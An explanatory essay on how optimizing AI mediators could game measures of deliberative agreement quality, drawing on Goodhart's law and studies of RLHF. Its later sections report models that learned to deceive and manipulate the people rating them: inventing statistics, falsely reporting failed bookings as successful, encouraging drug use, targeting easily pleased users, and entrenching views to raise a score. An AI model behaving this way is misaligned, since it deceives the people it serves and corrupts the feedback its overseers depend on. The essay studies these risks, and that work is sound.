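# How an optimizing AI could game measures of the quality of agreement

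## What makes an agreement good, and how is it measured?

An agreement-quality marker is an observable sign, other than the number of people who endorse a view, that their agreement rests on good thinking. Organisers of citizens' assemblies, polls and public consultations want such signs because the endorsement rate, the share of people who say they accept a statement, can be high for reasons unrelated to thought. Measuring the quality of agreement has become more pressing since researchers began letting AI systems draft the statements that groups vote on. Such a system, or the training and selection process behind it, can be an optimizer, meaning that it is rewarded for raising a score. An optimizer rewarded for raising a marker may game it, which means raising the marker without improving what it stands for. This can happen without anyone intending it.

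### High endorsement, poor agreement

Suppose a group has to decide whether farmers may keep laying hens in cages, and a mediator proposes the sentence "Hens should live as well as is practical." An egg producer who uses cages and a campaigner who wants every cage gone by next year can both sign it, because they interpret "practical" differently. Endorsement might reach 100 percent without the group having decided whether to allow cages.

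Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), who build AI mediators, warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that optimizing for endorsement in large groups "might lead to short, bland statements that say little of substance". They raise this as a concern about scale rather than a finding, since the statements in their own small groups were informative. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) wrote a rubric to distinguish useful consensus statements from merely agreeable ones. It gives marks for being a valid answer, being specific, giving reasons and acknowledging other perspectives. In their experiment, 44 students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on hiring, with a $50 bonus for those whose drafts won the most support from a panel that a language model simulated from real interviews. Some students could see only how predicted support changed when they edited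 the text. Others could also hear the interviewees explain their views, and these students' statements acknowledged more perspectives. The sample is small, but the quality of the statements differed even though both groups were trying to maximize the same measure of support.

Even when a statement is precise, the count can mislead, because people can endorse it without having thought about it. The political scientist James Fishkin is known for the deliberative poll, in which a representative sample answers questions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and answers again. *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*, from the participation charity Involve, quotes him applying a "deliberative discount" to opinions off the top of the head. They are real opinions, but they carry less weight as a guide to what the public wants. Once people have weighed a view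 against opposing arguments, with good information available, it becomes a considered judgment and the discount no longer applies. In nine national deliberative polls, 72 percent of 58 measures of policy attitude changed significantly, and on Fishkin's account the opinions on the rest deserve the same respect.

A considered judgment differs from an off-the-cuff one in how it was formed, which a tick in the "agree" box doesn't show. Survey researchers took up this problem decades ago. In *Opinion Quality in Public-Opinion Research*, Price and Neijens (1997) looked at what were then new techniques, such as deliberative polls and educational surveys, which were meant to produce public opinion of higher quality than an ordinary mass survey records. They asked what "quality" means there and what criteria could establish it. Their working definition is "better informed or more deliberative". Someone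 can be well informed without having deliberated, for example by knowing all the facts about egg production but never weighing them against each other.

### Four markers

Retest stability is the share of people who give the same answer when organisers later repeat a question in the same words. It is a proxy for having a settled view, since someone who made up an answer on the spot may well answer differently next month. Organisers have to choose the interval and decide whether moving from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree" counts as a change. In *Providing Information in Public Opinion Surveys*, van Knippenberg and Daamen (1996) gave people a policy problem along with information about the options, then examined how education and involvement in the issue affected the formation and stability of their preferences.

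A measure of whether people's views last has to start after the deliberation. Involve recounts that in a Danish deliberative poll on joining the euro in 2000, at least 20 percent of participants changed their minds more than once during the event, which is roughly what one would hope for from people who are learning. A follow-up three months later found that their new knowledge had lasted, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether they had kept their positions. Even after the event, a changed answer is ambiguous, since the person may have had no view before or may have since read something new and good.

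The next marker, reason-giving, is used as a sign that a view has some basis. Organisers ask an open question ("Why do you think so?") and a coder, human or machine, counts the relevant reasons. "Caged hens cannot nest or spread their wings" would count as a reason for a ban, but "it's just right" would not. The Discourse Quality Index, a more elaborate measure from political science, gives more credit for justifying a preference than for merely asserting it. Ravi and colleagues drew on it for their rubric. A coder cannot easily tell from a transcript whether someone would give up the view if their reason turned out to be wrong.

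Rebuttal resistance is the share of people who keep their view after hearing an argument against it. It comes closest to Fishkin's own test. Scoring it only requires asking people for their view, presenting a counterargument and asking again. The meaning of the score depends on how strong the counterargument is, because keeping a view after hearing a weak one proves nothing, and a person who stands firm against a strong one may just be stubborn. Involve cites a study of a citizens' panel on health priorities in which more deliberation opened some views to change and made others more entrenched. Rebuttal resistance scores entrenchment and well-founded confidence the same, so a score of 100 percent would be a bad sign if the rebuttal was sound.

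Finally, a minority report is a statement by those who disagree, recorded next to the majority's conclusion, like a dissenting opinion in a court case. It is taken as a sign that the majority has considered the best case against its conclusion. Dissent can be scored in two conflicting ways. One method counts unresolved objections and treats fewer as better, on the theory that a good process deals with people's complaints. The other gives credit when a minority report exists and the majority has answered it, on the theory that any real group of some size will contain dissent, so its absence is suspicious. A group in which nobody objects gets full marks under the first method and none under the second.

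Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes something between the two for statements that an AI drafts. Each draft would have to include a line that names the value conflicts still open. It would also carry an "erasure" penalty for critiques that it leaves out:

Erasure = sum over flagged critiques of (salience of the critique) × (1 − similarity of the closest clause in the draft)

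A critique with a salience of 1 whose nearest clause has a similarity of 0.7 would add 0.3 to the penalty. Similarity compares texts, so it measures whether the draft contains text similar to a complaint, not whether anyone answered it. Although the proposal is a blueprint for testing, it already puts the penalty, along with endorsement, into the formula that selects the winning draft. The AI would then be optimizing a sign of how a group treats dissent.

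None of the four markers measures whether what people believe is true. A group could hold a view for a month, justify it fluently, defend it against a rebuttal and reply courteously to dissenters, all while relying on a false figure about egg prices. In Price and Neijens's terms, the markers measure how deliberative an opinion is much more than how informed it is.

### The Habermas Machine

Nobody appears to have trained an AI on any of these markers. The nearest existing system is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that researchers at Google DeepMind trained to win endorsement for a single consensus statement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Other tools don't produce a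 consensus statement. Pol.is, for example, has people vote on one another's comments and maps the resulting clusters of opinion, which *Habermolt* (2026) describes as showing the shape of a disagreement without reducing it to one statement.

Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The participants never talk to one another. A language model (a fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022) drafts 16 candidate "group statements" from these paragraphs. A second, much smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16. The system then picks a winner from the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. Participants see several such winners, rate how far they agree with each, and rank them.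 They privately write criticisms of the top-ranked statement, and the system drafts a new set in response. They rank these too, then choose between the top-ranked first draft and the top-ranked revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The predicting model, or reward model, learned from the rankings of earlier participants. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every statement a score r for a given person and sets the probability that this person prefers statement a to statement b at

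exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

If one draft scores one point more than another, the person should prefer it about 73 percent of the time. The score in effect estimates how much that person will agree with the draft. The drafting model also learned from statements that participants had rated as high in quality, and quality ratings played a side role in training the reward model, but predicted agreement decides which draft wins. According to the 2026 article by Tessler and colleagues, the simulated election did the most to produce statements that people strongly endorsed in tests that removed parts of the system.

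The machine succeeded by the study's own measures. The experiments had 5,734 participants, all in the United Kingdom. In 75 of the groups, one member acted as a human mediator, with training and a generous bonus promised for each statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. Outside raters also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Across three sets of groups, people preferred the statement revised after criticism to the first one in 64 to 68 percent of cases. To rule out that they simply liked whatever came last, Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment in which some of the later drafts ignored the criticisms. Groups still ranked the drafts that used the criticisms higher.

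Agreement within groups also rose, by about eight points on average. This score is the percentage on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. In the first set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not change in a comparison experiment where people read and rated each other's opinions with no mediator, so exposure to other views alone is unlikely to explain the rise. Agreement rose similarly in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population.

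These are good results about endorsement and about opinion change within a session. Participants re-rated their positions immediately after the last round, so the eight-point change doesn't show what they thought a month later. In 60.3 percent of rounds, people said their view had not changed, yet in 66.6 percent they picked the final group statement over their own original paragraph as the best expression of what they now thought. It seems that some found the statement a better wording of a view they already had, while others may have found it vague enough to include their view.

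Critics have challenged the objective itself. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who works on the philosophy and ethics of technology, argued in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that the machine turns deliberation into optimizing wording for agreement. On his view, deliberation happens between people and takes trust, respect and a willingness to stay in a conflict. The experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect those they disagreed with, and without that measurement, he wrote, one cannot tell democratic engagement from an illusion of consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, likewise found that the design overrates agreement and leaves people only to produce and grade opinions. *Toward building deliberative digital media* raises a narrower concern, that showing people consensus statements from an earlier DeepMind model may amount to "leading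 the witness".

The developers distinguish common ground from forced agreement. They say a group statement can record a range of opinions, and people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process, a "settled disagreement", without agreeing with every line. In their 2026 article, Tessler and colleagues connect this to an idea from linguistics, that common ground consists of propositions people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs. On this view, "We agree on X and disagree on Y" would be a good result. Tessler and colleagues also grant part of the objection, writing that the original design set aside the quality of the opinions and gave priority to combining them fairly. They suggest assessing quality by looking at reason-giving and at consistency within the group, which the Deliberative Reason Index scores by comparing people's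 agreement on considerations with their agreement on policies.

This answers the charge of forcing people into one view fairly well, but it answers Sætra's point about what the experiments left unmeasured less well. It also makes the endorsement rate harder to interpret. If one person endorses a statement because she believes it, another because it reports the dispute fairly and a third because it is too vague to reject, all three add the same amount to the score. An optimizer rewarded for the total therefore gets no more reward for the first kind of endorsement than for the third.

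### An invented panel

An invented example illustrates the markers. One hundred people take part in an online process on whether to ban cages for laying hens. An AI mediator drafts a statement, collects criticism and redrafts it. At the end, 84 people endorse the result and 16 do not. Four weeks later, the organisers ask the 84 the same question again, ask for their reasons, and present them with a rebuttal, such as that a ban would raise the price of eggs for poor households and move production abroad. The dissenters may sign a minority report.

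| Measure | People | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse the statement | 84 | 100 | 84% |
| Repeat their answer after four weeks | 78 | 84 | 93% |
| Give two relevant reasons | 70 | 84 | 83% |
| Hold their view after the rebuttal | 66 | 84 | 79% |
| Sign the minority report | 5 | 16 | 31% |

This looks excellent by the standards of public consultation, but two calculations make it slightly less impressive. If nobody had a view and everyone said yes with a probability of 84 percent each time, about 71 of the 84 endorsers would still repeat their answer by chance. The retest is therefore evidence of stable views only to the extent that 78 exceeds 71. The counts also don't show how many people passed all three tests. Six endorsers failed the retest, 14 didn't give adequate reasons and 18 gave way to the rebuttal. If these are all different people, 46 of the 100 passed everything; if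 the failures overlap as much as possible, 66 did.

The five signatures are even harder to interpret. If the score counts open objections, five is decent, but zero would be better. If the score requires a report and a reply to it, the panel has the report, but the table doesn't show whether the majority replied.

Either careful thought or gaming by the AI could have produced all of these figures. People may have read about hens and egg prices, discussed the question, and mostly agreed for reasons they could name, with five of the 16 dissenters feeling strongly enough to write and the other 11 able to accept the outcome. Or the AI may have reminded people of their earlier answers just before the retest, given everyone the same two reasons to repeat, prepared them for the exact rebuttal they were about to hear, and worn down 11 dissenters until signing no longer seemed worth the trouble. Careful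 thought would be a reasonable guess if nobody had rewarded the AI for these figures, but a reward makes that explanation less certain because a measure tends to lose its meaning once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law).

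## Why does a marker fail once an AI optimizes for it?

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularized the version that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neither version explains why this happens, but Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that cause it. They write G for the goal and M for the metric used in its place. In the hen-cage panel, G is how far people's agreement rests on good thinking, and M is a marker such as retest stability.

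### Four mechanisms

In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest score selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose the organisers run the panel with twenty versions of the AI mediator and keep the one with the highest retest stability. A version that scored 93 percent probably left people with more settled views than one that scored 80, but it was probably also lucky, because some people with no settled view happened to tick the same box twice. Its score will tend to drop on a fresh panel. Manheim and Garrabrant think nobody can avoid this effect, since no marker tracks quality exactly.

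Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a marker to values where its usual relationship with quality no longer holds. In ordinary panels, perhaps 40 to 80 percent of people keep their view after a rebuttal, and a higher percentage may well accompany better thinking. But if all 84 endorsers keep their view whatever the rebuttal, they have more likely become stubborn. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limits.

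Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene. People with settled views tend to repeat their answers, but if the mediator reminds everyone of their earlier answer an hour before the retest, more people will repeat it without their views becoming any more settled. A marker and the quality behind it can also share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. In the panel, an interest in animal welfare might make people both think harder and list more reasons. Handing everyone a list of reasons would lengthen their answers without making them more interested in animal welfare.

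Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. If an egg producers' association knew that the government only listens to panels with high retest stability, it could try to pack the panel with people who never change their minds. This is close to Campbell's law, which holds that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it. The other party may also be someone the organisers reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a (possibly apocryphal) story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A mediator that earns credit for every objection it resolves could likewise provoke trivial objections to resolve.

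The mechanisms overlap in practice. The reminder before the retest is causal Goodhart if a careless organiser adds it, and a cobra effect if a mediator's reward leads it to add one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats adversarial effects as unlikely in the models of 2022, which were too weak to manipulate their own scoring, but cautions that its results might not hold for more capable models.

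### Quality plus error

Regressional Goodhart has a simple mathematical form:

M = G + error

The error is everything that moves the marker without reflecting quality. Suppose that across many panels G and the error are independent, and that each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a panel is picked because it has M = 3, G and the error each contribute 1.5 on average, because they have the same distribution and M is their sum. The panel's expected quality is therefore half its score.

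More generally, with independent normal errors, the expected quality is M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)). If the error had twice the standard deviation of G, the expected quality at a score of 3 would be only 0.6.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies the same model to picking the highest scorer out of N candidates. The top score grows roughly with the square root of 2 ln N, while the share of it that reflects genuine quality stays fixed. If the Habermas Machine's 16 drafts behaved as in the example with equal variances, the best-scoring one would have an expected M of about 2.5 and an expected G of about 1.25. The best of 1,000 would have about 4.6 and 2.3. Stronger optimization therefore raises expected quality but not the genuine share of the score, so the conclusion in *Photons = Tokens* that it "does not help" is true only of the share. An organiser who faced only this kind of error should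 choose the top scorer and discount its score.

This reassuring result depends on the errors following a bell curve, which makes extreme errors very rare. Heavy-tailed distributions, such as those of incomes or city sizes, produce extreme values far more often. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows how G changes among the top scorers as selection on M becomes stricter. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on quality.

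| Quality G | Error | Expected quality as selection on M gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Keeps rising, though M says less and less about differences among the top scorers |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law (heavy-tailed), independent | Rises, then falls back to where it started |
| Exponential | Heavy-tailed, and larger where quality is low | Falls to its minimum |

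In the third case, a higher score among the top scorers can be evidence of lower quality. Suppose the organisers look only at cases with M above 4. An excellent case (G = 1) needs an error above 3 to qualify, and a worthless one (G = 0) needs an error above 4. Under a power law, the larger this minimum error, the further errors tend to exceed it. If the probability density of the error falls with the fifth power of its size, the average error exceeds the minimum by a third. The excellent cases then score 5 on average and the worthless ones 5.33.

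For errors of this sort, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb that keeping a smaller fraction of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the ordinary correlation between marker and quality. With a correlation of 0.9, which is high for survey research, that means keeping at least about half of the candidates. Keeping only the best of 16 drafts would require a correlation of about 0.998.

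Agreement markers are percentages, so their errors are bounded and these theorems don't literally apply to them. But a stricter cutoff can still make a bad choice more likely. Imagine 10,000 possible ways of phrasing the mediator's messages. 9,800 are honest, and their rebuttal-resistance scores follow a bell curve centred on 80 percent with a standard deviation of 6 points. The other 200 entrench people and always score above 98 percent. If an organiser accepts any phrasing that scores over 90 percent, about 470 honest phrasings and all 200 entrenching ones qualify. Raising the cutoff to 98 percent leaves only about 13 of the honest phrasings but excludes none of the entrenching ones.

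Nobody seems to have measured how the errors of agreement markers are distributed. The closest evidence is about the reward models used to train language models. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts with open reward models and found mostly bell-shaped distributions of reward, which suggests light-tailed errors. They prove that harder optimization keeps raising quality if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. But they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and they give an example where the result fails without independence. In it, only middling cases have errors, so strict selection finds middling cases with large errors instead of excellent cases, whose scores are raised only by their quality.

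### Measuring people the AI can change

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that building many windmills changes the wind, so a planner who sites them by measured wind speed can invalidate the measurements. Similarly, an AI mediator chooses what panel members read, which objections they encounter and how to word those objections, so it can change both their answers and the thinking behind them.

When a deployed system changes the world that supplies its data, machine-learning researchers call this performativity. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the standard example of a recommender that changes its users' behaviour over time. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) sketches a case in radiology. Junior doctors who train on an AI's annotations learn to spot what it marks, senior doctors get out of practice,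 and the AI then learns from doctors' confirmations of its own suggestions. Their agreement would look like independent support for the AI, even though the AI had influenced their judgement.

Gaming of this kind also does more damage than falsifying a record. A teacher who changes test grades doesn't affect what the pupils know, but a mediator that makes people stubborn to raise their rebuttal resistance makes their thinking worse while their score improves. Asking people whether they thought the matter through may not reveal the problem, since someone who has become stubborn can sincerely say they did.

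Suppose the AI has 10 units of effort to spend on the panel. A unit of honest explanation adds 1 to both M and G. A unit of entrenchment, such as telling people that only the badly informed disagree with them, adds 3 to M and takes 1 from G.

| Explanation | Entrenchment | Change in M | Change in G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| 5 | 5 | +20 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | +30 | −10 |

Each unit moved from explanation to entrenchment raises the marker by 2 and lowers quality by 2. An optimizer rewarded for M will therefore put all 10 units into entrenchment, which maximizes the marker and minimizes quality.

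*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) studies the same choice for people being assessed, such as students, and establishes when a scoring rule can lead them to make real improvements. It warns against treating all effort to raise a score as gaming. If a mediator raised retest stability by explaining egg prices well, the higher score would be deserved. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a world with limited resources and a measure that omits some of what people value, and shows when optimizing that measure indefinitely drives overall value arbitrarily low. On a panel, the limited resource might be attention, because an evening spent rehearsing answers leaves less time to consider the question.

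In terms of M = G + error, each unit of entrenchment adds 4 to the error while lowering quality by 1, so the two move in opposite directions. Majka and El-Mhamdi have a formula for normal distributions that allows for this. Among high scorers, expected quality is about

M × (Var(G) + Cov) / (Var(G) + Var(error) + 2 Cov)

where Cov is the covariance between quality and error. With equal variances and no covariance, this gives the one half from before. They prove the result for cases where quality varies more than the error does, and there the fraction is always positive. If the error varies more, the same algebra can give a negative fraction. With variances of 1 for quality and 9 for the error and a covariance of −2, it is −1/6, so a panel that scores 6 has an expected quality of −1. Heavy tails are not needed for the marker to point the wrong way.

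An organiser who had checked the marker beforehand might have found a clear positive correlation, since nobody was entrenching anyone on those earlier panels. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a proxy must be validated under the selection pressures it will guide, because a correlation among ordinary cases does not establish what maximizing the proxy will do. It adds that not every proxy becomes harmful under optimization.

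### Selection without intent

The AI in the example could come to entrench people without working out that entrenchment raises its score. Suppose the organisers test two closing messages. One invites people to look again at the other side's best argument, and the other congratulates them on reaching a thoughtful conclusion. If people who saw the congratulation hold out better against the rebuttal, the organisers keep it, then test variations on it and keep the best of those. After a year they may have a mediator that is very good at entrenching people, although no one wanted this and the software contains no representation of the score.

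El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated something close to this with a simple recommender. It shows a user a series of numbers, and after each one the user asks for a higher or lower number. The user's taste at any moment is a blend of a fixed personal taste and everything the recommender has shown so far. The researchers generated 100,000 versions of the recommender, which differed only in how much they changed the number after each request, and scored them on a test that underestimated how quickly tastes drift. Test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true score of 986. The best true score of any version was 56,539.

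None of these recommenders used machine learning. Each followed a fixed rule, and the damage came from choosing between them with a test based on a wrong assumption about how malleable people are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the simulation suggestive rather than compelling, which seems fair because the simulated user is a single equation. The simulation does show that a respectable correlation and a selection step can be enough to cause damage.

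The effect also depends on whether the organisers are selecting panels or mediators. If they run many panels with the same mediator and publish only the best-scoring one, they mislead readers but don't change how the participants think. If they select the mediator with the best score, whatever raised that score will also affect the next panel. A repeat trial on new people would show whether a mediator had scored well by luck, but one that entrenches people in their views would score well again.

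### Is weak optimization harmless?

One could reply that these failures come from optimizing too hard. A mediator that picks the best of a few drafts optimizes far less than one that searches through millions of ways to influence people. Several of the models support this reply. With independent normal errors, any amount of selection improves expected quality, and even in the power-law case mild selection helps before strict selection hurts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly notes that "typical" outputs avoid extremal Goodhart. Trivedi and colleagues allow that people's adaptations to weakly capable systems may stay small.

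*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalizes this as "Goldilocks' Law". However little information a designer conveys about the true goal, there is some proxy that improves on present performance if the optimizer's capabilities are constrained enough. A sufficiently capable optimizer would still cause catastrophe. The result establishes only that such a proxy exists, so organisers can't use it to determine whether retest stability is one.

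How an AI raises its score depends largely on which method takes the least effort at the start. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can pass a threshold through either improvement or manipulation. They turn to improvement before manipulation becomes worthwhile if improving takes little effort, but only manipulate if it takes a lot. In every version of the model, however, people close to the threshold prefer low-effort manipulation. If a panel counted as sound at 90 percent retest stability, a mediator that had reached 88 percent would therefore have the strongest incentive to game the measure.

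With the original numbers in the effort example, weak optimization is harmful from the start because the first unit goes into entrenchment. Suppose instead that the first three units of explanation add 4 each to M and G, perhaps because people begin with simple misunderstandings about egg prices, and later units add 1 as before. An optimizer with three units spends them all on explanation and raises both M and G by 12. One with 10 units spends the other seven on entrenchment, for a total gain of 33 in M but only 5 in G. With 20 units, M rises by 63 and G ends up 5 below where it began. Weak optimization is harmless here because explanation raises M more per unit than entrenchment does until the misunderstandings run out.

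Developers often try to limit optimization by penalizing a model for departing from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model can behave as it did before almost all the time but, on rare occasions, do something that earns an enormous reward. This gives it a high average reward with a tiny measured departure, without improving quality. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this problem. Measures that are percentages of people largely avoid it, since one conversation can add at most one person to the count, but the penalty would still not stop a model from pushing people slightly in every conversation.

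Weak optimization also adds up, even though any single step might look too mild to worry about. A team that tries four phrasings a month and keeps the best makes 12 selections a year, each starting from the previous winner.

Maier and colleagues argue that no one can know in advance when further optimization will become harmful, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. Panel organisers are somewhat better placed, since they could estimate the quality of agreement by interviewing a few dozen people at length, and stop optimizing when quality no longer rises with the marker. They would have to repeat the interviews whenever the mediator changed, because a new version may have found an easier way to entrench people.

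## Do AI systems learn to change the people who judge them?

Developers already train AI systems on human reactions, so there is some evidence about what these systems learn to do to people. A system could get someone to misjudge a single answer without otherwise changing them, or it could change what they believe and want. Gaming an agreement marker would mostly mean changing beliefs, but the most direct evidence is about misjudged answers.

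### Convincing people of wrong answers

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the original model to get higher predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing. Their model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, then had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right, and earned twice as much for a correct choice. In a similar test, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

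Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The increase was largest for wrong outputs:

| Task | Source of the reward in training | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

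Without being told to mislead anyone, the model learned to invent more believable statistics, quote the passage selectively and stop contradicting itself halfway through an argument. Its faulty programs became harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators wrote for them. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before, yet between 71 and 90 percent of them made more errors, depending on the task and reward, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

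The models were small even for 2024 and the deadlines were tight, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a panel with a weekend to think. The experiment also didn't test whether the evaluators changed in any lasting way. They misjudged some outputs, but their opinions and ability to judge may have stayed the same.

### Rewarding approval

A chatbot that learns from its own users has more opportunity to influence the people who rate it, because it talks to them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by language models. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use when users wanted encouragement. A booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and a chatbot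 that answered political questions came to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

In another setting, Williams and colleagues simulated users who were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking. Users who went ahead were made to enjoy the experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Of the paper's settings, this is the closest to gaming an agreement marker, because the chatbot earned its reward by changing what the user did. The researchers themselves call this setting unrealistic.

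When only 2 percent of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their backgrounds and treated the other 98 percent properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity then found no difference between it and the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent such behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant started talking users out of booking instead.

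An AI mediator may not know which panel members are susceptible. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, examined this case by training a model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other Reddit users had ruled on whether the poster was at fault. Before this training, the model endorsed 34 percent of the posters ruled at fault. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of simulated users who wanted validation. Asking the model to tell them if they were wrong gave posters little protection, as endorsements rose by 11 points for those who asked and 13 for those who did not.

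The model could still distinguish people at fault from people who weren't, but it endorsed both groups more readily. When Zhang and colleagues let the model see during training what each user wanted, it mostly targeted the users who wanted validation instead. A mediator that reads everyone's written opinion, as the Habermas Machine does, might behave either way, depending on how much the writing reveals about who is easy to please.

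Both studies make the big assumption that language models react as people would. Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026), in *To Manipulate or Not*, ran 480 debates about climate change between pairs of models. They measured each model's opinion by asking it to rate a statement about the cause of climate change on a seven-point scale, and by tracking whether it accepted or rejected its opponent's arguments. The two measures gave the same position only about a third of the time. Instructing one model to manipulate the other had no consistent effect. A simulated panel could therefore look easy or hard to persuade depending on which models the researchers chose and how they measured the models' opinions.

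Some evidence suggests that real users reward similar things. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how the developers of a chatbot already in public use built models to predict whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. They found these predictions too easy to exploit to use directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. For instance, users often pressed thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common. The developers still used the predictions to help rank candidate replies, which is a weaker form of optimization. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed thumbs ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and found that users rated conversations favourably even when the conversations could disempower them, roughly by distorting their beliefs or steering their values and actions. The data can't show whether the same users would have liked a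 better reply even more.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each discussed policy topics with one of four versions of a chatbot. On a separate test in which a user pressed the chatbot to accept false answers, the version instructed to put accuracy above agreement was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the version without special instructions. Participants nevertheless found the accuracy-focused version less respectful and less satisfying. The experiment detected no clear difference between versions in how often participants changed their opinions. Training on approval could therefore make a mediator less candid without making it better at changing minds.

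### Training a system to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instructed 19 language models to move people towards positions on political issues. Each of the 76,977 participants, all adults in the UK, talked with one model and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The experiments establish what a system can do when someone wants it to persuade, but not that it would start doing so by itself.

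Hackenburg and colleagues compared two ways of training models to persuade. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added only 0.26 percentage points to the persuasive effect, which could easily be chance. The second used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points for open models, and raised the effect of one small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.63 points on average for commercial models, possibly because their candidate replies differed less from one another.

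The Habermas Machine selects its drafts in much the same way, but its reward model predicts how people will rank a statement rather than how far their beliefs will move, as in the persuasion experiments. An organiser could switch from predicting rankings to predicting belief change by changing the training data and keeping most of the software.

Some methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most effective instruction, which told models to provide many facts and evidence, had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. With this instruction, 62 percent of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Selecting replies for predicted belief change lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, while fine-tuning raised it by 4.9. The false claims seem to have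 been a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to fabricate information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

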